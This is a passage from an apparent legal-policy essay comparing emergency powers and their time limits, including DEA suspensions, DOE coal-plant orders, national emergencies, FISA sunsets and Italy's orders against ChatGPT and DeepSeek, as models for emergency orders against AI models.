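A court case had a more lasting effect. On February 3, 2012, a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the DEA's suspension of Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, because the government's evidence did not show an imminent threat. On February 29, after seeing more evidence, the same judge let the suspension go ahead. A senior DEA lawyer recalled him saying that he would never have blocked it if the DEA had presented everything at the start, and that judges thought the agency was "cutting corners". A DEA manager involved in the case said that suspensions began to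 slow afterwards.

The judge was right to expect evidence before closing a business, and the DEA lost 26 days because it had not supplied enough. But its lawyers then demanded more of investigators, who became reluctant to send them cases. In March 2015 investigators asked for the immediate suspension of a California doctor. They had pictures and text messages showing that he supplied opioids to three addicted patients in their twenties in exchange for sex. The lawyers replied that the file lacked the prescriptions and patient records, and explained what they needed.

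The lawyers said they heard nothing more for about 14 months. The DEA issued an order to show cause in September 2016, and the doctor surrendered his registration that November, about 20 months after the original request. Prosecutors, who had taken up the case separately, won a 30-month prison sentence. The lawyers reasonably wanted a case that would survive in court, but they could have asked investigators to collect the missing records within days. Like the FDA staff who wanted "water tight" evidence, they in effect raised the threshold for emergency action without any change in the law.

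Some of the fall may have been harmless. The DEA told the inspector general that more registrants voluntarily surrendered their registrations early in the period, and that prescriptions had declined. One field office obtained 134 voluntary surrenders in a campaign against pharmacies between 2013 and 2016. A surrender protects the public as quickly as a suspension, but nobody tests the DEA's evidence when a registrant surrenders.

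### Old evidence and present danger

Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the DEA, thought the new definition caused only one difficulty. If the alleged harm had occurred a year before investigators brought the case to the lawyers, the DEA could not show an immediate threat and would have to use the slower procedure. Under the FAA's approach, Esser's flights from 17 months earlier could still justify an emergency order.

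Both approaches put too much weight on how a violation is labelled. Fowler treated serious violations as urgent ones, while Patterson's reading would let a doctor escape suspension because investigators were slow. It is more useful to ask what will probably happen in the next few days or weeks, using past conduct as evidence. A doctor who traded pills for sex a year ago, and still has the same patients, may well do it again tomorrow. A pilot who flew with an expired medical certificate but has since renewed it is much less likely to repeat the violation.

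The same question would apply to an AI model. A jailbreak that researchers found months ago is still an immediate threat if it works and people are using it, but not if the provider has blocked it.

### The cost of setting the trigger too high

In 2017, opioid overdoses killed 47,600 people in the United States, about 130 a day. The death rate had risen from nearly 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 per 100,000 in 2017. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the DEA had responded slowly and rarely used its strongest tool after 2012.

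It is hard to say how many deaths more suspensions would have prevented, because heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl caused a growing share of opioid deaths, and suspending a pharmacy doesn't stop street dealers. But nearly 80% of people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had first abused a prescription opioid, so stopping a careless seller early could have prevented deaths years later.

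Each missed suspension did more harm because the alternative, a show-cause case, was slow. In cases from fiscal years 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide after receiving the judge's recommendation, and registrants could keep selling throughout. In 2014 the DEA set a target of 360 days for the whole process. Even after losing a registration, a doctor could apply for a new one the next day.

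In the earlier invented example, an order gains $50 million a day if the threat is real and loses $10 million a day if it is not. Suppose the law requires a 50% chance that the threat is real, and officials face one that is 40% likely. They cannot issue the order, although it would gain an average of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = $14 million a day. If the ordinary procedure takes 30 days, the 50% requirement costs $420 million on average.

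If the trigger is too low, an official may act on a threat that is only 5% likely. The order then has an average net cost of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = $7 million a day, or $35 million if a reviewer ends it after five days. Quick review can therefore limit the cost of a trigger that is too low, but not the cost of one that is too high, because in that case there is no order to review.

This favours Congress's approach to pilots over its approach to drug sellers, but only if the reviewer ends mistaken orders. If the reviewer approves almost everything, as Fowler did, a low trigger leaves mistaken orders in force for much longer. A high trigger is also easier to defend when an order harms many outsiders. Suspending a distributor can leave patients without painkillers, just as shutting down a widely used AI model can leave businesses without a tool they depend on. The better response is often a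 narrower order, such as one that stops shipments to a few suspicious pharmacies.

### Pipeline orders that lapse

Unlike these two laws, a pipeline law ends an emergency order if the reviewer is late. In June 2016, Congress gave the Transportation Secretary power to issue emergency orders to operators of gas or hazardous liquid pipelines. The power is in section 60117 of Title 49, with detailed rules in 49 CFR 190.236 and 190.237.

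An emergency order requires an "imminent hazard", a substantial likelihood that death, serious injury or major damage may occur before an ordinary proceeding could end. As in the phenformin case, whether a hazard is imminent therefore depends on how long the ordinary procedure takes. But the law limits the order to what is necessary to deal with the hazard. The Secretary must also consider the effect on supply to customers, and explain in writing how the order fits the hazard and why the department's other powers are insufficient.

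A company that receives an order can petition for review. If the department does not decide within 30 days of the petition, the order lapses, unless the Secretary finds in writing by then that the imminent hazard still exists. After that finding, the company can go to a federal district court without waiting for the department to finish its review, and the court must expedite the case.

Delay therefore disadvantages the department, as it does under FISA, but much less, because the Secretary can keep a pipeline order in force by signing a new finding. That requirement still has some value, because an official has to look at the hazard again and take responsibility for saying that it continues. A new finding also protects the public if the hazard is real and the review is slow. Requiring someone outside the department to approve the extension would make it much harder to renew orders routinely.

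The thirty-day period starts only when a company subject to the order files a petition. If the company prefers to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, the order can continue indefinitely, and customers such as Legion LegalTech cannot start the period themselves. Thirty days is also a long time for a hosted model. If Anthropic had petitioned under these rules on Monday, June 15, the order could have lasted until the middle of July without any decision or new finding, about two weeks longer than it did.

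## Sunset clauses and serial renewal

The Transportation Secretary can keep a pipeline order in force past its thirty-day limit by signing a new finding. Many emergency powers have an end date that the official who used the power can extend. End dates can apply to a single order, to the declared emergency that makes the order lawful, or to the law that grants the power. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. How much any end date protects people depends mostly on who has to act to keep the order, emergency or law in force.

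| What expires | Example | Time limit | Who must act for it to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order | Temporary restraining order | 14 days | A judge |
| An order | Suspension of trading in a stock | 10 days | The regulator, and only if circumstances change |
| An order | Energy Department order to a power plant | 90 days | The Energy Secretary |
| A declared emergency | National emergency | 1 year | The president |
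| A law | Section 702 of FISA | A date set in the law | Congress and the president |

A restraining order or an expiring law needs someone else's agreement to continue, but the Energy Secretary and the president can renew their own emergency measures without it.

### Eighty ten-day orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a stock without a hearing for up to ten days if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. In the 1970s, the SEC issued these orders back to back to suspend trading in one company, Canadian Javelin, for more than two years in total. The Second Circuit's opinion in *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission* describes two series of orders, one from November 29, 1973 to January 26, 1975 and the other from April 29, 1975 to May 2, 1976. At ten days each, that is about eighty orders.

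Sam Sloan, who owned thirteen shares, took the SEC to court. The New Republic describes him as a college dropout and former taxi driver. He argued the case himself and won 9–0.

In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use one set of circumstances to justify a series of orders suspending trading in a stock for more than ten days. Congress had given the SEC a separate power to suspend a stock's registration for up to a year, after notice and a hearing. If the SEC could keep renewing ten-day orders, it would never need to hold that hearing.

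In the Supreme Court, two concurring justices disagreed about how bad the practice was. Justice Brennan called the SEC's use of the power "flagrantly abusive". Justice Blackmun pointed out that Congress had known about successive suspensions when it amended the law in 1964, and he thought Congress had accepted their restrained use. He had a point, since legislators can seem to approve when they watch an agency stretch a power and leave the law alone. But treating inaction as approval also gives an agency a reason to stretch a power early and wait for Congress to do nothing.

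When the Supreme Court ruled, the last suspension had ended two years earlier and the SEC said it had no plans for another. The Court could still decide the case under an exception to mootness. As Oyez summarises the test, the government's action must be too short for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same person must reasonably expect to face it again. Legion LegalTech might have used this exception after the June order against Anthropic, since the order was too short for a full lawsuit and the government could have repeated it.

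*Sloan* still allows an agency to issue another order if circumstances change. A stock's circumstances may not change for months, but an AI model's change constantly as researchers find new jailbreaks and the provider releases new versions. An official could cite any of these changes to justify ten more days. A similar limit for AI would have to define how different the new danger must be, or require a judge to approve the second order.

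### Coal plants on ninety-day orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, passed in 1935, lets the Energy Department order power plants to run during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden shortage of electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), Congress added a ninety-day limit in 2015 for orders that may conflict with environmental law, but let the department renew them for as long as the department considers necessary. A challenger therefore cannot simply rely on *Sloan*, where the law did not mention renewal.

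The department used the power in response to 16 events between 2000 and 2024, and 23 more between January 2025 and October 1, 2026. Much of the increase came from grid operators asking to run plants at full output for a few days of extreme heat or cold. The department also began using the power to order old plants to stay open after their owners had arranged to close them, apparently without any request from the grid operators.

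The first was J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan that its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close on May 31, 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure and the plant's replacement power sources. Eight days before the planned closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available.

The table is current as of November 30, 2026. Its data come from the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) and *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025), with some 2025 dates from the Congressional Research Service.

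| Plant | Fuel | First order | Renewals | Latest order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | Coal | May 23, 2025 | 6 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | May 30, 2025 | 6 | February 18, 2027 |
| Centralia, Washington | Coal | December 16, 2025 | 3 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer, Indiana | Coal | December 23, 2025 | 3 | December 18, 2026 |
| Culley, Indiana | Coal | December 23, 2025 | 3 | December 18, 2026 |
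| Craig, Colorado | Coal | December 30, 2025 | 3 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton, Florida | Coal | June 4, 2026 | 2 | February 28, 2027 |

The department had therefore renewed these orders 26 times. Utility Dive reported in spring 2026 that the department had not let any of them lapse, and the department renewed every one that came due over the following months.

The Department of Energy argued in *Energy Secretary Keeps Coal-Fired Generation Operational in the Midwest* (2026) that Campbell had run regularly when demand was high and wind and solar output was low. The department had also projected in July 2025 that demand would exceed supply for 817 hours in 2030 if plants retired as announced, compared with about 8 hours a year at the time.

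The forecast is a good reason to worry about closing plants, but it only weakly supports calling the problem an emergency, because a shortage that builds over five years leaves time for ordinary planning. It also projected a shortage of 270 hours even if no plant retired. When the department wrote its rules for section 202(c) in 1981, it explained that a utility "must solve long-term problems itself".

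A long chain of renewals is not always an abuse. From June 2017 to March 2019, the department kept renewing, on request, an order that let two coal-fired generating units in Virginia run in breach of mercury limits while a company built a transmission line. That chain lasted 630 days, the same length Campbell's will reach when its seventh order ends. Unlike Campbell's, the Virginia emergency would end when the line was finished.

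### What the court could and could not stop

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit vacated the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The court held that section 202(c) applies only when a risk of substantial harm calls for immediate action by the department "in particular", as opposed to the states. States have decided which power plants open and close for almost a century. Congress also placed section 202(c) after two provisions that help states and utilities deal with shortages themselves, which suggested to the court that it was a last resort. The court warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

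Two weeks later, a different panel of the same court read section 4713 broadly and upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Judges defer to the government more on national security than on electricity, and states have no competing role in military procurement. An emergency order against an AI model could resemble either case, depending on whether officials present it as defence or as consumer protection.

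The Campbell ruling came 476 days after the order was issued and more than a year after it expired. By then, the sixth order in the chain was in force. Opponents had also objected to the first renewal on September 8, 2025, but the Department of Energy did not respond until January 21, after that renewal had also expired, in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). Opponents did not have to wait for that response before suing, because the Federal Power Act lets them treat thirty days of silence as a refusal. But if an order lasts ninety days and a lawsuit takes five times as long, an agency that keeps renewing can have a newer order in force by the time a court rules on an earlier one.

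The department issued its seventh Campbell order on November 13, two months after losing in court. Bridge Michigan's *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) reports that officials disagreed with the ruling and had asked the full court to rehear the case. They had some legal justification, because an appeals court's ruling ordinarily does not take formal effect while such a request is pending, and each renewal is a new order. *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026) reported on December 8 that the request had failed. Other groups are challenging the Indiana orders (Setty, 2026, *Groups Urge DC Circ. To Rescind 2 DOE Coal Plant Orders*) and the Pennsylvania order (Briseño, 2026, *DOE Accused Of Stretching Emergency Power For Pa. Plant*).

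Walton (2026) reported in November, in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, that Consumers Energy said it had spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open. That is over half a million dollars for each day since the planned closure. Danis (2026) explains in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that electricity customers across the Midwest will pay these costs even if a court overturns the orders. The department pays almost none of them, so it has little financial reason to stop renewing the orders.

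Two bills in Congress would restrict these orders. The Energy Bills Relief Act would apply the ninety-day limit to all emergency orders and cover only emergencies that exist now or will occur within six months. The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act would let the department delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked and no other measure would work. The second bill would probably be more effective, because the grid operator is outside the department and knows whether there is a shortage. If the department could still extend orders by itself, a shorter limit would mostly produce more paperwork.

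### Emergencies that presidents renew

Some powers become available only after the president declares a national emergency. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four such declarations were still in force, the oldest from the bank failures of 1933, and that they kept about 470 special powers available. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could also end one at any time by a majority vote in both houses, which the president could not veto. Each house was supposed to consider such a vote every six months.

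The Supreme Court removed the main check seven years later in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. It held that the House could not by itself cancel an official decision to let a man stay in the country, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. The same reasoning applied to votes to end an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, so in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a resolution that the president can veto.

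Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of each house, so a president can continue one with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245–182 to end it and the Senate agreed, 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes to override him.

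By mid-2025, presidents had declared about ninety emergencies under the Act, and nearly fifty were still in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Congress has ended one by law, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. The president who signed that law was already planning to end the emergency the next month.

These totals are weaker evidence of abuse than they seem. Most of the long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, and many members of Congress would vote for those sanctions if asked. But for over forty years neither house held the votes that the Act calls for every six months. In March 2025 the House even adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count towards the deadline for a vote on the first emergencies behind Trump's tariffs.

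The courts stopped those tariffs. Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this power does not include imposing tariffs. The majority did not have to decide whether trade deficits or drug smuggling were real emergencies. The dispute was about what the statute allows, as it was in the Campbell case and in Legion's argument that using a hosted model is not an export.

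Judges are more comfortable deciding whether a law covers an action than second-guessing a president about a threat. But this kind of review protects people only when an official goes beyond the law, so it would not help against a tenth renewal of sanctions that the law plainly allows. It was also slow in the tariff case, where importers had paid well over $100 billion before the ruling. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 has a simpler limit, letting the president impose tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, after which only Congress can extend them.

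Some members of Congress have proposed a similar rule under which every national emergency would end after thirty days unless both houses approved it. One current proposal would also limit orders against AI models to thirty days.

### Laws with an end date

An expiring law gives legislators the most control, because the power ends if they do nothing. When Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire on December 31, 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It kept an end date for the other two, which covered court orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a target between phones, and for a separate power to monitor suspected terrorists with no known group. Congress then extended those three repeatedly, with few changes.

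That changed after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using the business-records provision to collect nearly all Americans' phone records. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not allow this. The three powers lapsed on June 1, and the next day Congress renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection and created the outside advisers who now assist the surveillance court. The powers lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them, although the government could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

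Section 702, the programme for collecting foreigners' communications, followed a similar path until 2026. It was due to expire on April 20 that year. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026), the House rejected both a five-year renewal and the eighteen-month renewal that Trump wanted, so Congress extended it to April 30. The House then passed a three-year renewal with new conditions, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate would not take it up. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports that the House voted 261–111 for a second extension, to June 12.

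Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that a third extension of the surveillance law failed in the House on June 11, and the law expired the next day. States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026) calls this the first missed deadline in nearly two decades, although the Senate narrowly missed a midnight deadline in 2024.

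The surveillance did not have to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress have said that the surveillance court approved the programme's annual certification in March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials expected to keep collecting under it for twelve months, though phone and internet companies might argue that the government could no longer compel them to help. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) treats the claim that collection would "go dark" as a myth. The sunset clause therefore gave the government up to nine months' grace, which reduced both the danger of a sudden gap and the pressure on the programme's supporters to accept reforms.

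A government can also keep an expired law's rules in force by declaring an emergency. The Export Administration Act, the forerunner of the law that Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Anthropic, expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to continue the export regulations. Presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, so the earlier law's expiry made little practical difference to exporters.

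### Whether sunset reviews change anything

The theoretical case for expiring laws is good when a danger is new. Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that such laws let legislators act early, on poor information, and decide again when they know more. This argument fits AI well because legislators writing an emergency power today cannot know which of a model's abilities will prove dangerous or how often officials will use the power.

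Sunset clauses have a mixed record in practice. US states began attaching end dates to their own agencies in 1976, so that an agency would close unless the legislature renewed it. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that 36 states had adopted sunset laws and about a third of them had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system, in which a permanent commission with its own staff reviews the agencies. The state has abolished about forty agencies outright since 1977, many of them small. The commission also recommends changes to the agencies that survive, and these changes have probably mattered more than the closures.

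Counterterrorism laws are harder to end, because a legislator who votes to end one may be blamed for the next attack. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings, with a six-month limit. It kept renewing or replacing the act for about 25 years, then put many of its powers into a permanent law in 2000.

The US surveillance deadlines have had more effect, but mainly when something else had already exposed a problem. Congress renewed the Patriot Act powers with little change in 2010 and 2011, when most of the public did not know how the government was using them. It made large changes in 2015, after a leak and a court ruling. Critics could seek changes in a bill that had to pass, but the deadline did not provide the information they needed. Renewal bills can also expand a power. The 2024 renewal of Section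 702 tightened the rules for searching Americans' communications but also widened the range of companies that the government could force to cooperate.

A sunset clause for emergency orders against AI models would work much better with published figures on how many orders officials have issued, how many a reviewer has ended and what the orders have cost. Without those figures, legislators would have to rely on the agency that wants the renewal.

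### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a much stricter form of renewal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He worried that each terrorist attack would lead to a law more repressive than the last. Under his plan, the president could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months. The first two-month extension would need a 60% majority, the second 70%, and every later one 80%.

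In a Senate of 100, the number of votes needed would rise from 51 to 60, 70 and 80. At the final stage, 21 senators could end an emergency even if the president and everyone else wanted to keep it. Now, 34 senators can help a president continue an emergency that everyone else opposes. Ackerman cited South Africa's constitution, which requires 60% of the National Assembly to approve any extension of a state of emergency after the first.

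The plan's first step, which makes the president win a vote to continue an emergency, may matter more than the later ones. Only 41 senators supported the border-wall emergency of 2019, so it would have ended at the first vote even if renewal had required only a simple majority.

High thresholds also fail to stop an emergency that stays popular. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, French deputies extended a state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. The following July, days after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, they extended it again by 489 to 26. Both votes would have met the 80% threshold in Ackerman's final stage. That threshold would block renewal mainly once memories of the attack had faded, as he intended, but a new attack can restore the majority. His plan also needs a way to decide when a new emergency begins and the count starts again, a problem that *Sloan* left open.

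Other scholars objected to relying on votes. David Cole, in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), put more trust in courts and firm legal limits, because a large majority may willingly detain an unpopular minority. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), opposed having a separate set of rules for emergencies at all. Cole's concern applies in a milder form to AI companies. Even with poor evidence, an order against one unpopular company could win a large majority, including legislators who want to help its competitors.

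Ackerman designed his plan for national emergencies, and it would be clumsy for a single AI model because Congress could not sensibly vote every two months on whether a particular jailbreak was still dangerous. But making each renewal harder than the last does not require votes. The first renewal could be the agency's own decision, the second could require a judge's approval, and the third could require the agency to prove its case at a full hearing.

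### Do emergency powers only grow?

Ackerman's plan assumes that governments keep the powers they gain in an emergency. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule called this idea the ratchet theory and challenged it. If every emergency left the government permanently stronger, they argued, the United States should have lost nearly all its civil liberties by now. Instead, liberties have shrunk in emergencies and recovered afterwards, sometimes to a higher level than before. For example, Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 within three years, and protection for political speech later became much stronger.

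They also asked what would cause the ratchet. Officials may become attached to a new power, but the people it harms have a reason to organise against it. And if a power survives because it proved useful in normal times, keeping it may be a good decision. On this view, courts and legislatures that restrict emergency powers for fear of a ratchet will block useful measures in order to prevent a harm that rarely happens.

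One reply is that the overall level of liberty is the wrong measure. A country can have freer speech than it had in 1918 and still have a surveillance law, a sanctions emergency or a power over coal plants that officials use on weaker and weaker grounds. Emergency powers can also become ordinary law. France ended its state of emergency in November 2017, but only after parliament had put versions of several emergency powers, including house searches and restrictions on suspects' movements, into a permanent statute.

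Posner and Vermeule are right that emergency powers do not automatically expand. The FAA's emergency orders against pilots and other certificate holders fell after 1996, the DEA's suspensions fell by more than 90% in four years, and the FDA has ordered one food recall since 2011. Each agency faced resistance from organised pilots, a sceptical judge or its own cautious staff.

Their argument is weaker where the harm is spread thinly or hidden, because the people harmed are then unlikely to organise. Midwestern electricity customers each pay a small part of Campbell's costs, and the people whose phone records the FBI obtained with exigent letters did not know. The argument would only partly hold for an order against a widely used AI model. The company would notice immediately and have plenty of money to fight the order, but it might prefer to negotiate, and most of its customers would lose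 too little to sue.

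## Urgent orders against AI services in Europe

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI negotiated, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The EU's AI Act, which is largely a product safety law, has since given national authorities and the European Commission separate powers to take AI systems and models off the market. Under most of these procedures, other regulators review an urgent order before any judge does.

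### Four weeks without ChatGPT

ChatGPT had a data breach on March 20, 2023. Ten days later Pasquale Stanzione, president of Italy's data protection authority (the Garante), signed an order against OpenAI on his own. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023 (Google Translate VS GPT-4)* gives the text in two machine translations. Stanzione found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. He also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

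The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had twenty days to report what it had done and answer the allegations, and the order included instructions for appealing. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Most of the dates below come from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the decision that set the terms for ChatGPT's return, and from a judgment by Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

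| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 30, 2023 | The president signs the order |
| 6 | April 5 | The Garante's board and OpenAI's executives meet by video |
| 9 | April 8 | The board ratifies the order |
| 12 | April 11 | The board sets nine conditions |
| 29 | April 28 | ChatGPT returns to Italy |
| 583 | November 2, 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million, which it announces on December 20 |
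| 722 | March 21, 2025 | The Rome court suspends the fine |
| 1,084 | March 18, 2026 | The Rome court annuls the fine |

OpenAI had until April 30 to meet seven of the nine conditions, and the Garante would suspend its order once OpenAI had met them. The company had to publish a notice about its use of data, let people object to that use, let them correct or delete false information about themselves, and ask Italian users their age. For the other two conditions, it had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for proper age checks by May 31. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave EU users a new form to refuse the use of their data in training.

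The order's weak point was urgency. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and most of the problems on Stanzione's list had existed since its launch. The breach was recent, but the order did not mention it. Three days after the order, Carlo Blengino, a lawyer, objected on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, that it never explained why the matter was urgent. He also could not see how OpenAI could pick out data about people living in Italy from a training set that included American newspaper archives. Blocking access from the whole country seemed to him the only practical way to comply. Others on the list defended the Garante for enforcing the law against a much more powerful company.

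Protecting children was the best argument for acting at once. But the age check that helped bring ChatGPT back relied on the age users typed in, so a child could get past it by lying. If that check was enough in April, the Garante could have asked for it in March and given OpenAI a few days to add it.

### What the court decided

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to the regulator, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, and had not run the media campaign it had required in April 2023. That campaign was due after the service returned, when the Garante had already given up most of its leverage.

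OpenAI appealed. The court suspended the fine two days after a hearing, but required OpenAI to provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full sum. US restraining orders between private parties work the other way, with the side seeking the order providing the security.

A year later the court annulled the decision because the wrong country's regulator had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one EU country normally deals with that country's regulator, its lead authority. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main European base on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The court disagreed, saying that the law makes no such distinction and that a regulator still working on a case must hand it over once there is a lead authority.

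PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The court did not rule on the emergency order either, because OpenAI had appealed only the later decision. Three years of proceedings therefore left open whether the Garante had been right to stop ChatGPT. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante also removed the text of the fine decision from its website.

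### Can colleagues be a real check?

Stanzione could act alone under the Garante's own regulations, published in Italy's official journal (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2000). If a case is so urgent that the board cannot meet in time, the president may take a measure that would normally need the board's approval. The board must then consider it at its next meeting, within thirty days. Unless the board ratifies it, the measure loses its effect from the moment the president adopted it.

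An Italian order without the board's approval is treated as if it had never existed, so a company that had ignored it presumably could not be punished. This default rule is stricter than FISA's, under which unapproved surveillance only has to stop.

As written, the rule also applies only when the board cannot meet in time. The same regulations let the president call an urgent meeting immediately and hold it by video with only three of the four members. The March order quoted the rule without explaining why such a meeting was impossible. The 2000 version of the rule also reserved fines and certain bans for the full board. Those exceptions referred to a 1996 privacy law that Italy has since replaced, and the order did not discuss them.

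The board's other members had reasons to agree with Stanzione, their president. They relied on the same staff and file as he did. By the time they voted, the order was world news, and rejecting it would have embarrassed the whole authority. Stanzione also had a vote, so he needed only two colleagues for a majority if all four members took part, and one if three did. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist on the Nexa list, assumed on April 1 that the board would confirm the order.

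Still, the board heard from OpenAI before voting to ratify the order. Three days after ratifying it, the board replaced the open-ended ban with one the company could end by taking a list of steps. Anthropic had no comparable list when it lost its two models in June 2026.

Colleagues are probably a useful check on a president who acts rashly or from a personal motive, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake that the whole authority shares. The Garante made such a mistake, according to the Rome court that corrected it, when it concluded that it could still fine OpenAI after Ireland took over.

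### DeepSeek in two days

The Garante's next well-known order against a chatbot came from the full board. On January 28, 2025, the Garante sent questions to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. On January 30 the Garante found that people who had already registered could still use the website, and ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

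Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives the reasons for the order against DeepSeek. DeepSeek stored users' data in China, had no legal representative in the EU, and published its privacy policy only in English. The companies had also failed to answer the Garante's main questions.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek therefore had a chance to respond before the order, although one day is very short. The board was able to meet two days after sending its questions, which makes it harder to see why it could not have met in March 2023. But because the board had already approved the DeepSeek order, no ratification followed. The order calls the restriction "definitive" but describes the investigation as unfinished, and it sets no end date. Its main safeguard was an appeal to an ordinary court, which a foreign company had sixty days to file. The order also dates DeepSeek's privacy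 policy December 5, 2025, ten months in the future, a minor error that one more day of checking might have caught.

DeepSeek had already released the weights of its leading model, and the order did not affect copies that people had downloaded. But someone who runs the model on their own computer does not send personal data to China, so an order against the hosted service could still prevent most of the harm that worried the Garante.

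### Privacy as a reason for an emergency

The Garante published both Italian orders, which set out their legal grounds and where the companies could appeal. Outsiders could therefore criticise the ChatGPT order within days. In the United States, the June 2026 export order reached Anthropic in a private letter that did not describe the danger, and the Pentagon's reasons for its designation became public mainly through litigation.

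A regulator can publish its reasons more easily in a privacy case. Most of the evidence was on the companies' own websites, so the Garante had nothing to classify, and a judge would have no military assessment to defer to. The fixes were also fairly easy, since OpenAI could add notices and forms much faster than Anthropic could train a new filter.

A missing privacy notice is a weaker reason for an emergency order than a working cyberweapon. In the terms of the earlier formula, p was high in Italy because anyone could check whether the notice existed, but H was low for each day of delay, so giving OpenAI two weeks to respond would have done little harm. In June 2026, the US government claimed a very large H, but p was disputed.

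The privacy ground was also broad. As Blengino noted, the question of a legal basis for training on personal data affects machine learning systems in general, so the Garante could have used the same reasoning against many other companies. It has sometimes chosen a milder response. After complaints about deepfakes, it formally warned people who use tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make them (Garante Privacy, 2026).

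ChatGPT was unavailable under Italy's order for about ten days longer than Fable 5 was under the United States' order. ChatGPT was blocked only in Italy, though, and a participant in the Nexa discussion was still reaching it through a virtual private network. Each service came back because its company reached terms with the authority that had stopped it.

### Three months under the GDPR

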